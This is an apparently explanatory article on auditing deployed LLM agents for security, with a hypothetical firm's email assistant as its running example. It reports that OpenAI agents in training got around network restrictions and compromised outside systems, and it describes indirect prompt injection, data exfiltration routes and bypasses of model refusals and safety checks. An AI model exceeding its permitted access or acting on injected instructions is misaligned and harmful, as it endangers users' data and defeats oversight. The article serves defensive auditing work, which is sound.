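# Security auditing of deployed LLM agents

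## What a deployed agent consists of and what an audit asks

A security audit of a deployed LLM agent examines a working system in which a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, can also take actions such as searching a mailbox, changing a record or sending a message. The auditor tries to find out whether someone could use the system to gain data or powers they are not entitled to. Much of the work is familiar from auditing other software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces many practical failures to old problems such as excessive privilege, weak input checking and poor logging. The new part is the interface, where one stream of ordinary language may carry a user's wishes, a stranger's text and instructions that the system will act on.

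"Agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. For auditing purposes, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results.

In a hypothetical 500-person firm, staff share an AI assistant that can read staff email and shared documents, query the customer database, and draft and send email. It displays formatted answers in a browser window and remembers each person's preferences between sessions.

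### One request, step by step

An account manager at the firm asks the assistant what a customer has complained about this month and requests a draft reply. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness combines the firm's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the notes saved about this manager, and the request into one long text. This text is the context, which is everything the model reads at one step.

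The model only outputs text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. When its output has an agreed structure, such as a request to search the mail for a customer's messages from the last 30 days, the harness treats it as a tool call and runs it with credentials that the harness holds. If the search returns three emails, the harness adds them to the end of the context and runs the model again. If the model then outputs a database query, the harness runs that too and adds the customer's record. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

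InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a loop of this kind. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* adds that the prompt grows as the conversation does, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence from an email that arrived at step 2 may therefore still be in the context at step 40, unless the harness has trimmed it.

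The browser then displays the answer with its headings, links and any images. The assistant also saves a note that this manager looks after this customer, and the harness will put that note into the context next week.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as a formula:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here a_t is the agent's action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and the observations they returned, and M_t is the memory, which in this scheme includes the firm's standing instructions. The symbol ~ means the action is a random draw, so the same inputs can produce a different action on another run. Each action changes something outside the model and returns an observation, which becomes part of the record for the next step.

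### Why instructions and data run together

The manager's search returned three emails written by customers. If one of them contains an instruction, nothing in the model's design guarantees that the model will summarise the instruction rather than follow it.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An outsider places instructions in content that the agent reads on behalf of a user, and the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text in the CV telling the system to approve it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions to try to override the developer's rules. Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), would call much of that jailbreaking. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection"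 to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and he complains that developers who confuse it with jailbreaking dismiss it as somebody else's embarrassment. An attacker needs a staff login to attack the firm's assistant directly, but only a staff member's email address to attack it indirectly.

The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets them as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs allow no equivalent fix, because internally the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is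 a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf, when they lack that authority themselves.

Developers wrap each part of the context in a label that marks it as system instructions, user text or tool output, and they train models to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use these labels to tell the sources apart. They trained classifiers on models' internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation. The classifiers scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every line carried the user's label. They also scored text that sounded like a user's request mainly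 as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion between sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Newer models have narrowed the gap unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that models that keep following the system's instructions when a user contradicts them may still obey a conflicting instruction in a tool's output, which is where the firm's assistant reads the customer's email.

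Whether a better model could reliably separate instructions from data is an open question. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that the model explicitly represents which tokens are executable from its first layer on. Its models scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training, but the scores fall short of a guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based separation. It adds that even perfect separation would not be enough, because false data can corrupt what the agent puts into a tool call even when the agent follows no malicious instruction, and because agents often need to follow outside instructions, such as the documentation of a service they have to use.

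### The lethal trifecta

If a model might follow instructions in a stranger's text, the damage depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The firm's assistant has all three, because it can read the mailbox and customer database, receives email from strangers, and can send mail. Disabling the mail tool might not be enough, because the agent could also leak data by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click.

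Theft needs the whole chain, so breaking it anywhere prevents the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through the options for an email agent much like this one:

- The agent processes mail only from trusted senders, and the planted instructions never reach the context. (For the firm this would defeat the purpose, since customers are exactly the people whose mail it wants summarised.)
- The agent has no access to sensitive data, and there is nothing to steal.
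- The agent sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, and the data stays inside.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, and says that nearly all the vendors' fixes blocked the route by which data left. OpenAI now offers this approach as a setting called *Lockdown Mode*, which limits web browsing to cached pages and disables ChatGPT's agent mode, among other restrictions. According to OpenAI's help page, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and apps that stay enabled may still leak data.

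Other harms require fewer conditions than data theft. An attacker can mislead the account manager about a customer just by getting text into the context. Altering a customer's record also requires a tool that can write to the database, but no data has to leave the firm. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed Meta's version because its third property includes changing things as well as communicating. Meta's rule allows an agent any two of the three properties without supervision. Soon afterwards, Willison, writing as simonw (2025) on Hacker News, withdrew part of his praise, arguing that untrusted input plus the power to change things can do harm even when the agent has no private data.

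Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Human approval is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval prompts, and only 13.6% of them caught it. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for such prompts, and the testers were not working on their own code. Even so, the figure is low enough that an auditor should not treat an approval prompt as a reliable safeguard.

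### Controls in code and controls in a model

The restrictions above are of two kinds, and the difference determines how much an auditor can conclude from a test. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary code or infrastructure enforces, whatever the model outputs. If the firm's mail server refuses every recipient outside an approved list, no wording in an email can change that. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. A model-based control depends on a model's judgment. Examples are training the assistant to ignore orders in emails and running a second model that screens incoming mail for them. Model-based controls lower the chance of a bad outcome, and the best current ones lower it a great deal.

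An outside firm tested the check that Anthropic made the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026. The firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's announcement says that the check relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk". Within three weeks, Willison (2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said he had got past the check in 80% of tries. Willison later accepted that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent had not followed any injected instruction. The firm's result may well be accurate for the kind of attack it tested, but it doesn't show how well the check stops other kinds.

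*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and place an independent check between the model and every protected action. The paper also considers the objection that these checks are themselves code, and capable agents find holes in code. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared software-package service and then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper attributes this failure to incomplete coverage, because the restriction applied to direct connections but left an indirect path open. That seems right, but a firm may not know all its indirect paths, and finding them is a large part of an auditor's job.

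Code also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has specified precisely. A mail server cannot apply "Do not share sensitive data" until someone decides which data are sensitive, and a model's judgment is useful for that decision. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) suggests designing the system so that the model makes only narrow decisions over structured inputs. A model can resist manipulation far more easily in that setting than when it reads arbitrary text.

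### What an audit asks

A safety test scores a model's outputs on a set of inputs, so the score describes the model. An audit examines a specific deployment, which includes the model, its harness, its tools and credentials, and the people whose content it reads. Anthropic says the 720 attempts measure the underlying model, not the full safeguards of any given deployment.

The same model can pose very different risks in different deployments. If the firm ran a second copy of the model to summarise public web pages, with no login and no tools beyond the page reader, the planted text that could empty the customer database through the assistant would produce a bad summary instead. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison between a tightly sandboxed agent and one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

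Testing the model alone cannot establish whether an agent's actions are authorised. Siu and colleagues formally define the context of an authorisation decision as six items: the prompt, the record of earlier steps, the memory, the state of the outside systems, the set of authenticated sources, and a map of who may access what. In their formula, the model picks its next action using only the first three. The same order to delete a file may be routine housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why, so something outside the model has to hold that information.

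So the verdict on the model can differ from the verdict on the whole system, in either direction. If the assistant follows a planted instruction and tries to mail the customer list to a stranger, the model has failed a test. But if the mail server blocks the message, no security violation has occurred under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The model may also resist every injection while the harness queries the database through an account that can read every customer's record. Any employee can then get records they have no right to see just by asking for them.

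An auditor of the firm's assistant would ask who can put text into its context, under whose authority each tool call runs, how information can leave, and what the assistant carries over into later sessions. A suspected violation becomes a validated finding only when the auditor has demonstrated it in the running system.

Auditors use a list from OWASP, a non-profit long known for its lists of web security risks, to label findings in terms that other people will recognise and to check that they have not skipped a whole category. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a shared language and names a public case for six of the ten categories. One of these cases, listed under the first category, is EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

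| Code | Category | In the firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A customer's email diverts the assistant from the manager's request |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The assistant uses its permitted mail tool to send something harmful |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A database query runs with more access than the person asking has |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside supplier's connector turns out to be malicious |
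| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Applies only if the firm lets the assistant run code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false note saved today distorts answers next month |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Does not apply while the assistant works alone |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One wrong record spreads through automatic mail and reports |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation leads a manager to approve a bad message |
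| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The assistant takes harmful actions that nobody, attacker included, asked for |

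## How an audit proceeds from inventory to validated finding

An audit of the firm's assistant begins with an agreement about what the auditor may test. The auditor then lists the assistant's parts, maps how information moves between them, searches the code and settings for mistakes, and tests suspected weaknesses on a running copy. The audit produces a list of findings that the auditor has demonstrated. Researchers have automated much of the searching and testing, and their results give some idea of how far to trust a scanner's warning or a test that found nothing.

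### Scope and permission

The auditor starts from the firm's account of what the assistant does and what would count as harm. The auditor and the firm use this account to write a short document naming the systems and test accounts the auditor may use, the hours, and whom to call if something breaks. The firm can grant permission only for its own mailboxes and database, so the auditor leaves alone the systems of the company that hosts the model, and of any outside supplier whose connector the assistant uses, unless those companies also agree.

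The document also has to list the possible attackers. When an employee persuades the assistant to open a colleague's private file, that is a violation only if the list includes the firm's own staff. Published studies differ on whom they include. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) includes malicious users who share an agent with innocent ones, while *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) excludes insiders and social engineering.

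An audit with a narrow scope can miss real flaws. Zha and colleagues examined servers built for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. In one widely used server, which lets an agent operate a web browser, three ordinary tools used in sequence could send a file from the user's machine to an outsider's web page. The vendor at first said this was outside the project's declared security scope, then patched the file-upload handling about two weeks later.

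### Inventory and responsibility

The auditor compiles the inventory from source code, configuration files, supplier contracts and the firm's list of accounts, recording the version, owner and credentials of each part. The firm's assistant has a model, a harness, standing instructions, tools for mail, documents and the database, a supplier's connector, a store of saved notes, and the web page that displays its answers.

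Permissions need particular care because they go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner reviews its broad permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored at start-up. The inventory should therefore record what each part may do on the day of the audit and when the system checks that permission.

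*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a standard record for all this, called Agent-BOM, which stores an agent's capabilities and execution states as a linked graph. The paper assumes that the software collecting the data does so faithfully. An auditor can't assume that, and would do well to compare the record with a source the agent's own software did not produce, such as the identity system's list of issued credentials.

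The owner column matters because several parties control different parts. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work roughly as follows:

- Model developers assess the general risks of their models and work on defences against prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool misuse.
- Deployers, such as the firm, isolate the agent, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs where appropriate.
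- Outside services that agents visit may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke.

The Forum also defines providers of tools and harnesses but assigns them no specific duties. This gap is awkward for the firm, whose connector comes from such a provider. The Forum represents model developers, and it suits its members to make deployers responsible for most of the controls enforced in code. But this division also matches who can change each component. If the database tool logs in with an account that can read every customer's record, only the firm can replace that account. The supplier has to repair a connector that mishandles file paths, though the firm can switch it off in the meantime.

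### The map of flows and trust boundaries

Next the auditor maps what passes between the listed parts and marks the trust boundaries, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) defines as points where content, authority or state moves between parties with different levels of trust or privilege. Its examples include outside content entering the context, saved memory entering a new session, and the agent calling a tool. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends supplementing this kind of threat modelling with taint tracing, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes as tracking how untrusted data moves through the system.

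For the firm's assistant, a first version of the map might look like this:

| Flow | Who can influence it | What the auditor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to context | Anyone with a staff member's address | Whether anything limits what outside text can lead to |
| Shared document to context | Staff, and any outsider who can edit it | Which outsiders can edit |
| Tool call to customer database | Anyone whose text is in the context | Whether the query runs with the manager's access or with wider access |
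| Tool call to mail server | Anyone whose text is in the context | Whether the server restricts recipients |
| Answer to browser | Anyone whose text is in the context | Whether images load without a click |
| Conversation to saved notes to next week's context | Anyone whose text was in the earlier context | Whether a note records where it came from |
| Supplier's connector to harness | The supplier | Who approves updates |

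The auditor then joins the rows into paths. One path runs from a customer's email through the context to the mail server within a single request. Another runs from the same email into a saved note, then into a database query a week later, when people may have forgotten the email. The auditor tests these paths in the later stages, so any path missed here will probably go untested.

### Static analysis

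Static analysis means examining a program's code and settings without running it. The auditor runs a scanner on the assistant's code and configuration and gets a list of warnings, each pointing to a line or a setting. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner of this kind, built for agents written mainly in Python.

Agent Audit's main check automates taint tracing inside the code. It marks values that an outsider might control, such as function arguments, the model's output or data from a web request. It then follows each value through the function to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code, starting a program or sending a database command. Suppose the firm's customer-lookup tool pastes a name from the model's output into a database command. The scanner would flag this with a starting confidence of 0.90 because the code is inside a tool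 function. Warnings in ordinary code start at 0.55, and the developer sees any warning scoring 0.30 or higher.

If the scanner finds a safeguard along the path, such as a parameterised query, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. The lookup tool's score would then fall to 0.18, and the scanner would suppress the warning. That is sensible for a parameterised query, but the scanner applies the same multiplier for a simple type check, and checking that a value is text does not make the text safe.

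The scanner looks for passwords and keys left in files by comparing text with more than 40 known patterns. It then measures how random each match looks using Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. A string of one repeated letter scores 0 bits per character, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. The scanner discards low-scoring matches because placeholders tend to score low. It also lowers its confidence in any match from a test file.

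The scanner also reads MCP configuration files in nine formats. It looks for servers with overly broad file access, unverified sources, exposed secrets, and missing authentication or isolation. In the firm's case, it might flag a connector that can read the whole shared drive but needs only one folder.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities, some reproduced from published cases, and compared it with two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit. Precision is the share of warnings that are real, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of real flaws found and FP is the number of false alarms. Recall is the share of real flaws found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of flaws missed.

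| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 40/46 = 87.0% | 40/42 = 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 10/10 = 100% | 10/42 = 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 11/11 = 100% | 11/37 = 29.7% |

Bandit's row adds up to 37 cases instead of 42, and the paper doesn't explain the other five. Nothing important changes if Bandit missed those too, which would make its recall 26.2%.

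The choice of cases matters more. Ten of the 42 cases concern MCP configuration, and Semgrep found none of them. Twelve concern exposed credentials, and it found one. Assuming no case falls under both headings, Semgrep found nine of the other 20. Much of Agent Audit's lead therefore comes from checking places that Semgrep's rules do not cover. This wider coverage is useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence of which scanner analyses ordinary code better.

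Other teams also found that general-purpose scanners miss most flaws specific to agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) measured a recall of 14–25% for established scanners on flaws in the software that runs an agent, though it was also presenting an alternative to them. It attributes the low recall to older benchmarks, which contain web applications and code libraries but no prompt builders, memory writers or permission gates.

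Semgrep's perfect precision on small samples built around known flaws did not carry over to real software. On 100 MCP servers, Zha and colleagues could confirm only 27 of its 141 reports, or 19%. The scanner flagged dangerous operations that nobody could reach or that the surrounding code already constrained. The small samples probably contain little harmless code to trigger false alarms.

Scanners that check agents' settings and add-ons have also done poorly. *CatchBench* (2026) compared rule-based checks on 1,187 agent configurations with the trivial policy of flagging every capability. The checks had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for the trivial policy. Those scores imply that the checks raised precision from about 43% to 51% but missed 9% of the real problems, which flagging everything would have caught. In *After the Party* (2026), three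 scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In a reference sample, the static scanner correctly passed 95% of the harmless add-ons but caught only 22% of those it should have flagged.

Static analysis is still useful. Agent Audit scans 22,009 lines in under a second, so a firm can run it on every code change, and its warnings show the auditor where to test. But it traces data only within a single function, and because it doesn't run the agent, it can't establish whether a planted email would ever lead the model to call the faulty tool.

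### Running a controlled copy

For the tests, the auditor needs a copy of the assistant with the same harness, permissions and safeguards as the real one, but with invented customers and test mailboxes. The auditor uses the warnings and the map to test the copy, and records what it does. The copy must be isolated, including from indirect routes out such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents got out. Zha and colleagues worked only on local copies of public code inside isolated virtual machines.

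#### AgentFuzz

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically varied inputs. Ordinary fuzzers change bits and characters, which is of little use when the input is a request in English. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer built for agents. AgentFuzz first finds dangerous operations in the agent's code. A language model then reads the names of the surrounding functions and drafts requests intended to lead the agent to those operations. AgentFuzz runs the agent on these requests, measures how close each one came, and revises the promising ones. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the dangerous operation.

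AgentFuzz examined 828 places in 20 open-source agents where the code performs a dangerous operation. It reported 34 flaws across 14 of the agents, and the research team confirmed all 34 by hand. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that used static analysis to find candidate flaws, reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones in the same agents. Many of the false reports concerned operations whose inputs users couldn't control, or that the developers had protected in ways the tool didn't detect.

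Testing with a harmless value can overstate the danger, because a model might pass that value along but refuse a harmful one. Liu and colleagues checked for this and could exploit all 34 flaws, but for 14 they first had to get past the model's refusals or the developer's written instructions to the model. Developers had often used such instructions where an ordinary check in code would have worked.

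The team also reviewed 83 places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored harmful text during one exchange and used it in the next. If that sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws among the nearly 800 places it passed, though a single case is weak evidence for this estimate. The paper's recall of 97% is higher than the estimate implies because it counts only flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found.

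#### AgentLens

AgentLens, built by Lv and colleagues, looks for flaws that involve several steps. It starts with a graph similar to the auditor's map. Each node is a component, such as a tool or a memory function, and each edge shows one component calling another, passing it data or controlling when it runs. It then attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes, drawing on public vulnerability databases and a language model's analysis of the code. It also attaches the guardrails it finds, such as permission checks, input filters and requests for human approval.

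From this graph it extracts paths that begin where an outsider can supply content and end at a sensitive operation. It removes paths that duplicate others and ranks the rest:

Priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Here severity is the total for all weaknesses on the path, and length is the number of components. Each is divided by the highest value among the remaining paths. If the most severe path had half the maximum length, it would score 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Longer paths score lower because more steps must succeed for the attack to work. An auditor short of time would start at the top of the ranking, but Lv and colleagues tested every path.

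A language model then writes a realistic task of up to five turns for each path, and AgentLens runs it against the agent with its defences in place. The team fixed the conditions for a violation before the tests, and security experts reviewed the results. On five open-source coding agents, the numbers shrank at each step:

| Agent | Components with a possible weakness | Candidate paths | Validated vulnerabilities |
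|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

On average, the audits found 14 paths and 8.8 validated vulnerabilities per agent, or 63% of the paths, in about 40 minutes each. Goose had five times as many suspect components as Aider but fewer paths, so the number of suspect components doesn't reliably predict how much testing is needed. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers, which identify known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. Six of these are code injection flaws, and two let an agent reach files outside its workspace. The paper reports only tests, with no known use of these flaws by attackers.

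Whether a finding counts as validated still depends on the test scenario. In one case, Aider asked the user to confirm a web request but never checked whether the address was internal to the network. AgentLens confirmed that Aider would make the request, which shows that the address check is missing. But the scenario included instructions from the user as well as input from an outsider, and one of the user's instructions asked for that address. A stranger's project file could do the same damage only if the user were cooperative or careless.

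### Comparing the tools

Lv and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on two agents and checked every result by hand. In Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 real vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3.

Some of that gap comes from the tools' different purposes. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger and was tested on agents with a web service, whereas Aider runs in a terminal. Agent Audit does not run the agent. Its warnings for Langflow included harmless dummy keys in test files.

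Each tool's developers also ran its main evaluation, and tools tend to do better in their own developers' tests. Agent Audit found 95% of the flaws in its developers' benchmark but no real flaws in Langflow when a rival team ran it. No outside team has yet evaluated AgentLens. In its developers' test on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, it found 15 with no false alarms, while the same language model working alone found at most two. The developers concede that the model may have seen those flaws in training, and that nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the five agents. AgentLens found seven or eight flaws in each of five repeat runs on Aider, but those runs all started from the same graph, so they don't show how much the results would change if AgentLens rebuilt it each time.

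The case for testing by execution seems strong. Teams led by Liu, Lv and Zha each found that many warnings from static analysis were not confirmed in the running system, and they give similar reasons. The evidence that execution finds most of the flaws is far weaker.

### When a test fails

A failed test can mean that the agent is safe, that the attempt was poor, or that the test copy lacked something the attack needed. Zha and colleagues therefore sort results into three levels. A candidate is a plausible path, and a reported finding adds a proposed test with a predicted effect. The finding is confirmed only when a person reproduces that effect on an isolated machine. Their tool, SCAN-MCP, produced 150 reports on the 100 servers, and they confirmed 124. Reproducing some of the other 26 required a login or a storage service that the testers didn't have, so those may be real.

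Filtering out weak candidates also discards some real flaws. When the team switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, reports rose to 519 and precision fell from 83% to 32%, but the extra reports included 44 real flaws that the filters had removed. A firm with a small security team may still prefer the shorter list, as long as it doesn't treat the list as complete.

The model's actions vary between runs, which adds to the uncertainty. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, n tries will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The auditor would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and those tries would test only one wording of one attack. Benchmarks of injection resistance therefore run hundreds of attempts.

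A limit enforced in code is easier to verify. To check a list of approved recipients on the mail server, the auditor can read the rule, confirm that all the assistant's mail goes through that server, and send a few messages to see whether the rule is active, without having to try hundreds of variations.

### Writing up the finding

Suppose the auditor puts a meaningless marker in a fake customer's record and a test email in the copied mailbox. A test user makes the account manager's usual request, and in 3 of 20 runs the marker arrives at an outside test address. This shows a violation but not its cause, so the auditor repeats the runs with an ordinary email in place of the test one. If the marker still reaches the outside address, the test email was not the cause.

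Zha and colleagues ran a similar check on 19 confirmed flaws that each involved several tools. When they repeated each test with only the final tool, the effect did not occur in any of the 19. This is good evidence that the combination of tools caused the effect, and that someone reviewing each tool alone could have missed these flaws.

The written finding describes the path, the rule the assistant broke, the conditions and success rate, and the control that failed, and includes enough of the logs for someone else to check it. It also names who can fix the problem. Here the model followed an instruction in a customer's email, and the mail server accepted an untrusted address. The auditor can send the test email to the model's developer, who may use it to make the next version more resistant. The firm can immediately restrict who the mail server can send to, and the auditor can then repeat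 the test.

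## Tool permissions, code execution, network access and secrets

The inventory lists the assistant's tools, but a tool's name can leave out much of what the tool can do. The auditor therefore works out each tool's effective rights, meaning everything a call could read, change or send. The tool's code, the credential it uses and the network it can reach all limit those rights. If the customer lookup uses an account that can also delete records, only the lookup's own code prevents a bad request from deleting them.

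For the firm's assistant, the auditor might start with these entries:

| Tool | Purpose | Effects the name does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Find a customer's messages | Opens any mailbox that its account can read |
| Mail sending | Send a reply | Can attach shared documents and write to anyone |
| Customer lookup | Read one record | Can change records if its account has write access and its code lets a change through |
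| Supplier's connector | Fetch files from one folder | Can read the whole shared drive |

Even a tool that only reads can send data out. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 tools of a public benchmark by their effects. Forty-four only read the user's own data, 24 wrote or sent something, and one fetched web pages. The address this last tool requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. When Shavit exempted the tool from a set of security checks, the estimated share of successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

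Default credentials are another common source of unexpected rights. Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, includes a component called Code Interpreter that runs programs an agent has written. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the default role (a named set of permissions) in AgentCore's starter toolkit gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's account and full access to the account's database tables and stored secrets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported problems with the default roles, and AWS then added a warning that they are for development and testing.

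The auditor also has to consider tools in sequence, as with the browser server that Zha and colleagues examined.

### Ordinary tools that can run any program

Arbitrary code execution means an attacker can make a machine run any program they choose. It matters more than any other permission because the program can use every file, credential and connection available to it. Suppose the firm now lets its assistant, which previously had no tool for running code, analyse spreadsheets by writing and running short Python programs.

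NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Four failures recurred in the agents that the team managed to exploit: tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, unrestricted outgoing network traffic, secrets that the agent could read, and access for too many people, which is an identity problem. The article doesn't give the number of agents or how many had each failure, so auditors can't use it to estimate how common these problems are elsewhere.

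The most obvious route to code execution is a command line, a text interface for starting other programs. Developers like to give agents one because it replaces dozens of separate tools. But anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to choose the commands the agent runs.

Allowing an agent to run only a few commands, such as installing a package and running a project's tests, restricts it much less than it seems to. A package contains someone else's code, which can run during installation, and a test runner executes whatever the test files contain. An attacker who can choose the package or write the test files can use these commands to run arbitrary code.

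A tool that only writes files can also lead to code execution. Some files contain instructions for other programs, including start-up scripts, lists of MCP servers and the skill files that extend an agent. If the agent can change one of these, another program may later run what it wrote. The auditor therefore lists every location the agent can write to and checks whether any program executes files from there.

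The red team also routinely defeated defences that relied on prompts or on a second model judging the agent's actions. It recommends these controls, in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated people use the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that cannot change its own configuration.
3. Block outgoing traffic except to the destinations that the task requires.
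4. Keep secrets out of the agent's environment, and issue short-lived tokens where possible.
5. Install packages only from vetted repositories.
6. Give the agent only the tools that the job requires.
7. Limit lasting storage, and never let the agent write where a program will later execute files.
8. Use recent models, especially as judges.

The NVIDIA team ordered the controls using its judgement from experience, and one of the sandboxes it suggests is NVIDIA's own. Still, the first seven controls work with any model.

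### Sandboxing

A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to the rest of the machine. For the spreadsheet tool, the harness would start a new sandbox containing no credentials and copy in the one spreadsheet the manager chose. The agent's program would run there with a time limit, under an account with few rights. Afterwards the harness would copy out the result and destroy the sandbox, along with anything the program had left in it.

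The sandbox may be a container, which shares the host's kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own. A virtual machine generally gives stronger isolation, because a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape from a container. Careless set-up can undermine both. If the firm gives the sandbox write access to a folder on the host, and a program on the host runs files from that folder, the agent can run code on the host without escaping the sandbox.

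The auditor runs harmless programs inside the sandbox that try to read files outside it, change its settings and leave a marker that lasts into the next session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test its unreleased models to do a further check before the main tests, in which the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. This seems sensible when the agent may be better at finding such weaknesses than the person who configured the sandbox.

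### Default-deny egress

Egress is network traffic leaving the environment where the agent runs. Under default-deny egress, the network blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an approved list. The firm first works out which connections each task needs. Spreadsheet analysis probably needs none, while the mail tool needs to reach the firm's mail server. The firm then enforces the list somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as a firewall outside the sandbox, and records blocked connections.

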